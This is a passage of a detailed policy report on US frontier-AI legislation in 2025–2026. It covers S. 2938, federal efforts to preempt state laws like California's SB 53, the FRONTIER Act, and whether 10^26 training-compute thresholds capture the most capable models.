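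Some coverage misstated what the bill requires before deployment. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, more accurately described developers submitting information before they deploy. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* instead reported that a developer could not deploy a model until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* described "testing and approval before deployment".

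The department could delay a release by making repeated requests. The bill doesn't limit the number of requests, give officials a deadline for finishing their tests or provide an appeal. A company that released its model with a request still unanswered would risk a fine. The text doesn't give the department a veto, although Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason. Still, a hostile Secretary might get much of the effect of a veto through delay.

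A later law would have to grant the power to require approval. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing and certification, and update it at least yearly. The programme would also develop options for government control, "including potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match people in most tasks and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control.

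The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The ban on deployment has no end date, but a duty to join a closed programme would seem hard to enforce.

### Why a new threshold needs Congress

The Secretary could propose a new definition of "advanced artificial intelligence system" by rule, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Like an ordinary bill, the resolution would have to pass both chambers and go to the President for signature. The Secretary could therefore do little more than suggest a change, although a formal proposal would at least give Congress a worked-out definition to consider.

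The bill gives no reason for this arrangement, but it fits the bill's stated purpose of supplying Congress with evidence and leaving regulatory decisions to Congress. It also prevents an administration acting alone from lowering the threshold to bring in hundreds of small companies, or raising it to 10^28 so that the programme covers no one. Biden's executive order had left such changes to the Secretary of Commerce.

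Requiring Congress to act makes the definition slow to update. If better methods let a developer reach the same abilities with 5 × 10^25 operations, the new model would escape testing until Congress acted, and most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The senators seem to have expected this problem, because the Secretary's plan has to account for "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency". The replacement definition could be a test of capability rather than a count of operations.

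### The arguments for and against

Supporters mostly value the information the bill would give the government. MIRI argued that officials would learn what the most advanced systems can do before the public could use them, and that the department would learn to evaluate them. It also wanted the plan for permanent oversight to address superintelligence developed abroad. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the bill "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails", quoted in MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

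In a September 2026 letter to the Senate's leaders, the same group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), joined other organisations in asking for binding government safety standards and more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The letter goes further than S. 2938, which sets no safety standard that a model must meet and whose ban doesn't cover internal use.

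Opponents mainly worry about the burden on American companies. Reason argued that developers would spend time and resources on compliance that they could otherwise use to maintain the country's lead in AI. That burden is hard to judge because the bill doesn't specify how long testing would take. A company that already runs its own safety tests might worry more about handing over its model's weights than about the paperwork.

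The objection about confidentiality is stronger. Coyle (2025) noted in the blog post *S 2938 Introduced* that no provision would stop the department from sharing what it received, on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. That act already exempts trade secrets and properly classified information, so a member of the public is unlikely to obtain a model's weights through a request. But the bill would put copies of weights from several rival companies in one department without new funding or a security standard for protecting them. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, had required companies to protect such weights with guards and limits on outgoing data.

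Coyle also called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly become active regulation, and noted that nothing in it forbids the department to regulate. An agency needs authority from Congress to regulate, however, so the lack of a prohibition isn't enough. The department could plausibly write rules on what participation involves, but a rule that made release depend on a good result would be much harder to defend.

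### Other federal bills of 2025

S. 2938 was the main federal bill of 2025 to set conditions on the deployment of frontier models. The most similar proposal came from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Her office published a summary of it in December 2025. The proposal was much larger but included the same Energy Department programme for "advanced AI systems", which she kept in the discussion draft of March 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) attacked that draft, partly because it would have the Energy Department study nationalisation.

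Two other bills would regulate AI developers without singling out the largest models. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the day after S. 2938, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over harm the systems cause, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Hawley's S. 321, listed in a January 2026 tracker by the law firm Steptoe, would separate American AI development from China's.

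### Where the bill stood in late 2026

The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, the only action listed in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, an entry on a bill-tracking site. Blackburn, who sits on the committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), she might have enough influence to get the committee to consider the bill, but industry opposition could still stop it.

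The Hugging Face attack gave the sponsors a new argument. Solender reported that in September 2026 they pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes Hawley as saying that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "firm it up". Speaker Mike Johnson thought AI companies could regulate themselves, and President Trump called the fear of AI taking over a hoax.

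Senate leaders were working on a different bill. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. They also discussed a power to block the release of unsafe models, which companies could challenge in court. Critics wrongly claimed that S. 2938 contained such a veto. The talks had stalled by 29 September, and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's chairman, said the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported his frustration at the delay.

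Hawley had meanwhile announced the AI Agent Accountability Act with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. The bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that their agents could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

S. 2938 does not appear to have received a committee vote by early December 2026, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold the Senate 56 to 44. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, has called for independent testing, which may help such a bill. The bill would still need some Republican votes to reach 60, and the signature of a president who opposes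 new AI rules.

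## Federal attempts to override state frontier laws

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would add a federal duty to the state ones. Much of the federal effort in 2025 and 2026 instead aimed at preemption, which means overriding state law with federal law. The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, the Senate considered penalizing states financially for having them, and President Trump signed an order against them. In early December 2026, SB 53 was still in force, and New York was registering developers under the RAISE Act.

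### Voluntary testing instead of a rule

After dropping the reporting and export rules, the Trump administration relied on companies to cooperate. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends policies to federal agencies and imposes no duties on developers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, tests new models from companies that agree to take part. Neither the plan nor the testing programme appears to set a threshold for frontier models. A voluntary programme can work without one, because no company has to determine whether a duty applies to it. But a developer can keep its most worrying model out of the programme without breaking any rule.

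Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), introduced a federal definition of "covered frontier model" in June 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides how well a model must do on the test to be covered. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, then give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

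This definition covers only hacking. A model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws would not qualify, whatever its training compute. The order also states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise a mandatory licence. The government could still require one under another law, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to do so for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

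The Action Plan was fairly mild about state laws. In a passage that CNAS (2025) reproduces, it advises against sending federal AI funding to states with "burdensome AI regulations", but also against interfering with states' rights to pass prudent laws. The passage includes no test for distinguishing burdensome rules from prudent ones. According to AGORA's copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan also calls for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, to evaluate whether state AI rules hinder its work. LawAI, a legal research institute, praised the plan for rejecting the "maximalist position" of a moratorium that the Senate had voted down three weeks earlier.

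### What the House moratorium covered

House Republicans put the moratorium in section 43201 of the One Big Beautiful Bill, a budget package. The committee's version would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Before the vote, lawmakers changed the wording to cover laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI "entered into interstate commerce" and to exempt criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House passed the package by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025.

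The bill's definitions did not depend on size, so an email spam filter would have met them as easily as a model trained with 10^26 operations. According to the text in the *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*, an AI model was any software component that applied AI and turned inputs into outputs by calculation, statistics or machine learning. The bill used a 2020 federal definition of "artificial intelligence", which DLA Piper quotes as a "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The term "AI system" was broader and covered roughly any software, hardware or tool that runs even partly on AI.

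The bill let states go on enforcing several kinds of rule:

- laws whose "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal obstacles to AI or make it easier to deploy
- requirements that come from federal law
- requirements under generally applicable laws, if the state imposes them in the same way on other systems with comparable functions
- reasonable fees and bonds based on cost, again if AI gets the same treatment as comparable systems
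- any provision to the extent that breaking it is a crime

A law against fraud would have survived under the third exception, quoted in Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), because it applies whether someone commits fraud with a chatbot or a spreadsheet.

### Whether it would have stopped SB 53

SB 53's main duties would almost certainly have fallen under the ban. A frontier model is an AI model on any reading. A developer might have had trouble showing that a duty to publish a safety framework "limits" or "restricts" a model, but the words "or otherwise regulating" would have covered that duty. The exceptions would not have helped California much, because SB 53's main purpose isn't to make AI easier to deploy, its disclosure rules apply only to frontier models rather than generally, and it relies on civil rather than criminal penalties.

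California's best argument would have concerned internal use. If a developer had kept a model in-house, the state could have argued that the model had not "entered into interstate commerce" and that the law's internal-use summaries were therefore outside the ban. The developer could have replied that its engineers in several states were using the model for a national business. It is also arguable whether the ban would have covered the whistleblower chapter, which regulates how an employer treats its staff and affects models only indirectly.

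Under the criminal exception, California could apparently have enforced a law making it a crime to release a frontier model without a transparency report, even though the milder civil version would have been void.

The House text barred enforcement for ten years from the date of its enactment, regardless of when a state passed its law. It would therefore have applied to SB 53, even though the bill gained its transparency rules a week after the Senate vote. If the moratorium had been enacted in July 2025, SB 53's main duties would have been unenforceable until July 2035. The same is true of New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature had passed in June.

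### The Senate's price and the 99–1 vote

The Senate Commerce Committee released a different version on 5 June 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) contrasted the House's direct prohibition with this "funding-conditional approach", under which states that regulated AI would lose federal subsidies from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme. Built In's *What Trump’s ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ Means for AI Regulation* put the amount at $500 million and reported that states wanting a share could not enforce laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI.

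California could have kept SB 53 under this version by giving up its share of the money. A state with a large budget might have been able to afford this, but a poor rural state would have found it much harder. The Senate removed the provision entirely on 1 July, by 99 votes to 1.

Supporters of AI preemption tried again in November 2025, when House Republican leaders, with Trump's encouragement, looked for a way to add it to the annual defence authorisation bill. Lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to this bill because Congress passes it every year. The leaders gave up in early December after opposition from both parties, and Trump signed his executive order about a week later.

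### The December 2025 order

Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), criticizes "50 discordant" state standards and assigns federal officials several tasks.

| Who acts | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 |
| Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
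| Commerce Department's telecommunications agency | Make states with such laws ineligible for BEAD money not meant for building networks, as far as federal law allows | 11 March 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal consumer law preempts state laws that make models alter truthful outputs | 11 March 2026 |
| FCC | Consider a federal disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws |
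| White House advisers | Draft a law that preempts conflicting state AI laws | No date |

The order names only one state law, Colorado's, which isn't a frontier law. But Commerce's list must include laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. SB 53 doesn't dictate what models output, so the department would more likely object to the reports it requires from developers. A listing would only record the department's opinion. In court, California could argue that a company writes its own framework and may redact trade secrets from it.

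The order also directs agencies to consider a second funding condition, for discretionary grants. A state with a conflicting AI law would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce that law while receiving the money. If California accepted a three-year grant on these terms, SB 53 would remain law, but the Attorney General could not enforce it during that period. An agency can impose such a condition only if the statute authorizing the grant permits it.

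The proposed federal law must not override state rules on child safety, on data centres (apart from general permitting reforms) or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. These limits do not bind the task force.

### Why an order cannot displace a statute

Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state law. Federal regulations can too, if the agency acts within the authority Congress gave it. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials. It can use a power granted by Congress, as Biden's reporting order did with the Defense Production Act, but Congress has given no president the power to cancel state AI laws.

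Every state AI law was therefore as enforceable the day after Trump signed the order as it had been before, and SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote in an op-ed quoted by Broadband Breakfast that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Trump more or less concedes this in the order, which calls for legislation and directs officials to act "consistent with applicable law".

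The administration can still challenge state laws in court, but the grounds the order lists look weak against a frontier law. One is that a state unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. SB 53 reaches developers outside California, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California pork law that mostly affected farms in other states. Another is that existing federal regulations preempt the state law. The administration had dropped the two federal frontier rules, so a court would find few regulations that conflict with SB 53.

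The FTC's theory also fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act poorly, because the order asked the commission about laws that make models alter truthful outputs, and neither act requires that. On 1 July 2026, almost four months late, the commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, under the statement federal regulation would implicitly override a law like Colorado's 2024 AI act wherever the two conflict. EPIC told the commission that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

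So far the administration has had more success through pressure. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's act, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled. In Utah a letter was enough. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, Broadband Breakfast reported, and the bill died. Neither method has had the same effect in California or New York. On 29 November Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute, which suggests that no judge had yet accepted either against the two states' frontier laws.

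### The bills of 2026

The White House sent Congress its National Policy Framework on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework is a recommendation with no legal force, so the next step was up to Congress.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt three state laws on frontier developers. The draft would also have established CAISI in statute and had the Secretary of Commerce appoint its director. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against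 the three-year freeze on state laws, warning that the industry would use it in court to get state measures struck down.

The same two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) takes its definitions of "foundation model" and "deploy" and its 10^26 threshold almost word for word from California law. Its financial tests are different. They cover the previous 36 months, include affiliates, and set thresholds for both revenue and spending on AI development. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, and a "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

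| Frontier developer, with affiliates | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion in revenue a year; $300 million spent on AI in three years | Large: must publish a framework | Not large: no framework |
| $20 million in revenue a year; $1.2 billion spent on AI in three years | Not large: no framework | Large: framework and yearly audit |
| $10 billion in revenue a year; $12 billion spent on AI in three years | Large: must publish a framework | Very large: also needs an assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

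The bill is stricter than SB 53 in other ways. Its list of critical safety incidents includes theft of model weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face attack might well have counted. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, which the Secretary could renew. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

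In return, section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. Most of what the state frontier laws do falls in these areas.

| Part of SB 53 | House moratorium | FRONTIER Act, section 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency report | Unenforceable | Unenforceable |
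| Incident reports | Unenforceable | Unenforceable |
| Internal-use summaries | Probably unenforceable | Unenforceable |
| Whistleblower protection | Unclear | Probably survives |

California could dispute the second column by arguing that SB 53's obligations aren't "new" because the law was already in force. But the ban covers enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests otherwise. Unlike the June draft, section 9 has no end date.

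Section 9 would also leave gaps. The first company in the earlier table would no longer have to publish a framework under California law, and federal law would not require one. The ban on state incident-reporting requirements covers "an AI model" of any size, while the bill's own definition of an incident mainly covers frontier models. The Commerce Department could raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation but not lower it. If it raised the threshold to 10^27, the federal rules would no longer cover a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, and states still could not require its developer to report incidents.

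House leaders referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, the last action listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan began rewriting it after the November election. Her 19 November outline replaces section 9 with "floor preemption", under which federal law displaces weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their own successors with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

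Meanwhile, the White House returned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditing. The accord is not legally enforceable, and it can't preempt state laws or exempt companies from them. If a company broke its promises, however, a state attorney general might question whether it had misled the public.

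### The case for one national standard

The usual argument for preemption is the cost of complying with many different laws. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a December 2026 panel that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most and might drive some services out of certain states, as Keith reported. He also worried that states would define AI products differently. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

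These numbers are weak evidence about the effects of frontier laws. About $561 billion of the savings is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast pointed out that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The bill count includes AI laws of every kind, only a handful of which are aimed at frontier developers. Those few laws apply to perhaps eight companies and share most of their definitions. A small business that builds an app on another company's model has no obligations under them. The companies they cover face a modest burden, mainly separate filings, different incident deadlines and an Illinois audit.

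A better argument is that catastrophic risk is a national problem. A stolen model or an AI-designed pathogen would not stay in California, and state officials can't run classified tests. Some defenders of state power accept this. Doug Fiefia, the Utah lawmaker behind HB 286, told the same panel that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the country's governors backed a similar split on 22 November, with Washington overseeing national and international risks and states governing the use of AI in areas they already oversee.

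### The case for state authority

Under that division of labour, frontier laws should be federal. The states respond that Congress hasn't passed one. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, no binding transparency rule would have applied to frontier developers anywhere in the country, because the House offered nothing to replace the state laws. The FRONTIER Act is much harder to criticise on this ground, since it would replace the state laws with mostly stricter federal duties.

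States can also act sooner than Congress, which has been slow to pass any AI rule. A federal law that preempted the states might therefore stay fixed for years while the technology changed. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". (Keith's report places that freeze in the "Frontier AI Act", but it comes from the June draft.)

A federal floor would let states go further, and Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. But a floor gives companies less uniformity, and someone would have to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a federal law required companies to report every theft of weights within 15 days, while New York required reports within 72 hours but only if the theft hurt someone. New York's deadline would be shorter, but the federal rule would cover more thefts. A court might let both stand, leaving companies with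 two procedures again.

Under clauses in California's and New York's laws, developers can meet state incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must first accept the federal standard as equivalent to or stricter than the state's. A developer that declares it will follow that standard then satisfies the state rule, even if it reports only to the federal government. New York's amended law has a similar clause. These clauses let the state decide whether the federal standard is good enough, whereas under preemption Congress decides. They cover only incident reports, so a company would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports.

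No federal standard seems to qualify so far. Executive Order 14409 offers developers early testing but doesn't require them to report incidents, and the September accord consists of private promises. The FRONTIER Act's incident rules would probably qualify, but none of the December panellists was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

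## Whether training-compute thresholds pick out the most capable models

SB 53, New York's amended law, Illinois's SB 315 and the main federal bills all use 10^26 training operations as a proxy for dangerous ability, which nobody can measure before a model exists. The proxy works only if ability tracks training compute fairly closely. In 2025 that relationship weakened among the most capable models, and developers have since published so little about their largest models that outsiders often can't check how closely the two are related.

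### Estimates for named models

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, keeps a list of models that it believes took at least 10^25 operations to train, the European Union's threshold. The list runs to about mid-2025 and has 33 entries. Only two have an estimate above 10^26, and eight have no figure.

| Model | Epoch's estimate | Epoch's confidence | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision | Yes |
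| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Uncertain |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision | Uncertain |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision | No |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision | Probably not |

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, describes three methods for estimating training compute. If a developer publishes the model's size and training data, Epoch calculates the number of operations with the usual formula. If only the chips and the training time are known, Epoch multiplies the chips' combined peak speed by the training time and an assumed utilisation rate, typically 30 to 50 percent. If the developer publishes neither, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the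 new model's compute from its score. The final estimate is the median across the benchmarks.

To test the benchmark method, Epoch applied it to models whose training compute it already knew. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. An error of 2.2 would be enough to move GPT-4.5 from 6.4 × 10^25 operations to 1.4 × 10^26, above the 10^26 threshold. Epoch doesn't use the method on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores also reflect the compute they use while answering.

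Grok 3 is the model most likely to exceed the 10^26 threshold. Epoch's documentation gives a margin of a factor of three for its most confident estimates, and a third of Grok 3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26 is still 1.5 × 10^26. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch used the likely size of Anthropic's earlier models to estimate a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, with the threshold in the middle. For speculative estimates in general, its documentation gives a margin of a factor of 31 either way.

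Estimates from different sources for the same model can differ by more than that factor of 2.2. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts two Chinese models at about 3 × 10^24 operations, which it says is 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 would then have taken 3 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26, at least four times Epoch's estimate. That would make it a frontier model under California's definition, while Epoch's estimate would not. OpenAI presumably knows whether the model qualifies, but an official relying on public information would not.

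Epoch records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, while California's SB 53 adds it to the compute used in the original training run. A model slightly below the threshold in Epoch's database could therefore be above it under the law.

### GPT-5 and the break in the pattern

Until 2025, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Transformer calculated in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue the trend.

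If Epoch's figure for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5 was also trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI could have released its new flagship without a transparency report even if SB 53 had been in force that August. If the forum's figure is right, GPT-5 could be above or below the threshold.

Epoch also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-5 a score of 150.0 and xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, 147.4. The difference is small, and the top of Grok 4's uncertainty range almost reaches GPT-5's score. But Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, probably several times as many as GPT-5. A compute threshold between the two would therefore have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, even though GPT-5 scored higher.

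Josh You, an Epoch analyst, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the popular name for an update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, a little over half its estimate for GPT-4.5.

Training compute is still a useful guide to capability. Epoch's benchmark method works only because scores and compute rise together across the whole range of models, and a model trained with 10^22 operations won't compete with Grok 4. But at the top of the range, where the laws set their thresholds, an outsider can't tell which model is better from a twofold or fivefold difference in compute.

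The comparison can't be made for 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GPT-6 Astra first in September with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162, but none of the three seems to have a public compute estimate with a stated method. The same month, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, then over a year old, as the largest known training run. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another LessWrong post, guesses 1.3 × 10^27 for a model that is "probably Mythos 5", but this is one person's inference. All of these models may well be above 10^26, but that is a judgement about their developers' resources, not a measurement.

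### How many models are above the line

With Grok 4 added to the two on Epoch's list, three models have a public estimate above 10^26. The true number is almost certainly higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected that about 10 notable models would have passed 10^26 by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

Epoch makes the projection by simulation, first extrapolating the size of the largest training run from trends in chip spending, chip performance per dollar, and training duration. It then distributes the other models below that maximum in the pattern observed since 2010 and counts those above the threshold. Two further scenarios show how much the count depends on the inputs.

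| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off and few companies keep up | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads to many companies | About 80 | 528 |

These figures are counts of training runs, not products. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which was built from it, as one model, and leaves out models that developers never disclose. The count would be higher under a law that treats each modified version as a separate model, as SB 53 can.

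Another 2025 forecast, using the same database, simulated how companies would distribute their releases across levels of compute. It gave a 90 percent interval of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. A small state office that reads transparency reports could handle 45 models but might not be able to handle 148.

Slower growth may explain some of the gap between the three known models and the projected 30, since GPT-5 shows that leading developers stopped enlarging their training runs for a while. Secrecy probably explains a good deal of it too. If the largest run had kept growing at the fivefold yearly rate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, somebody would have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by the summer of 2026. There is no public evidence that anyone did or didn't.

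The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) called the growing number of covered models "scope creep" and pointed to California's yearly review as the remedy. A fixed threshold gets easier to cross as chips improve. Chip performance per dollar has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's trends page. If cloud prices followed, the $123 million run of 10^26 operations in the earlier example would cost about $55 million two years later.

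### Why strong open-weight models stay below it

Cheaper computing hasn't brought most open-weight models near the threshold, because developers have become very economical with active parameters. Mistral Large 4, a mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral, has 49 billion of them. By the usual formula, the training data it would need to reach the line is:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 4.9 × 10^10) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 tokens

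A model of Mistral's size would have to train on about 340 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. The two Chinese models in the LessWrong post, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, each trained on about 15 trillion. Training a model of Mistral's size on that much data would take 4.4 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the threshold. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion active parameters to reach the threshold, more than 20 times as many as Mistral's has.

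Reinforcement learning would not easily close the gap. At the earlier estimate of about 10 operations per parameter for each generated token, the model would have to generate and learn from about 195 trillion tokens after pre-training.

A developer could therefore publish a very capable model of this kind and have no obligations under SB 53, provided it had never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold also makes Lawfare's concern about Airbnb less pressing for now. Airbnb could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a Qwen model only if that model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Epoch's figure for Qwen-2.5 72B is 7.9 × 10^24.

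The exemption matters more because open models are not far behind. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concluded that any ability at the frontier will probably be freely available within a year, in models that run on a personal computer. If a covered company finds in March that its new model gives useful help with a pathogen, an uncovered developer might publish a model with the same ability the following winter, and California would have a report only on the first model.

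### Four ways ability departs from compute

#### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), this and better hardware would gradually weaken rules that rely on compute. Cheaper hardware brings more ordinary models above a fixed threshold, while better algorithms let dangerous ones stay below it.

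In Epoch's test of its benchmark method, DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, took about 10^24 operations to train but scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24. Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 and scored like a model trained with 2.6 × 10^25. Part of these differences is noise in the method. Still, a regulator who knew only the two models' training compute would have thought Llama was further ahead of DeepSeek-V2 than the scores suggested.

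Mixture-of-experts design can make a model more capable for the same training compute. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that a model that activates one parameter in 8 performs like an ordinary model trained with about three times the compute, and one that activates one in 30 performs like an ordinary model trained with about six times the compute. These estimates are a forum writer's readings of a single research paper. If they are roughly right, a model of the sparser kind trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would match an ordinary one trained with 1.2 × 10^26, but only the ordinary one would count as a frontier model.

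#### Distillation

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI rules through chips, lists distillation among the main weaknesses of compute thresholds. Distillation is probably one reason open models catch up so fast.

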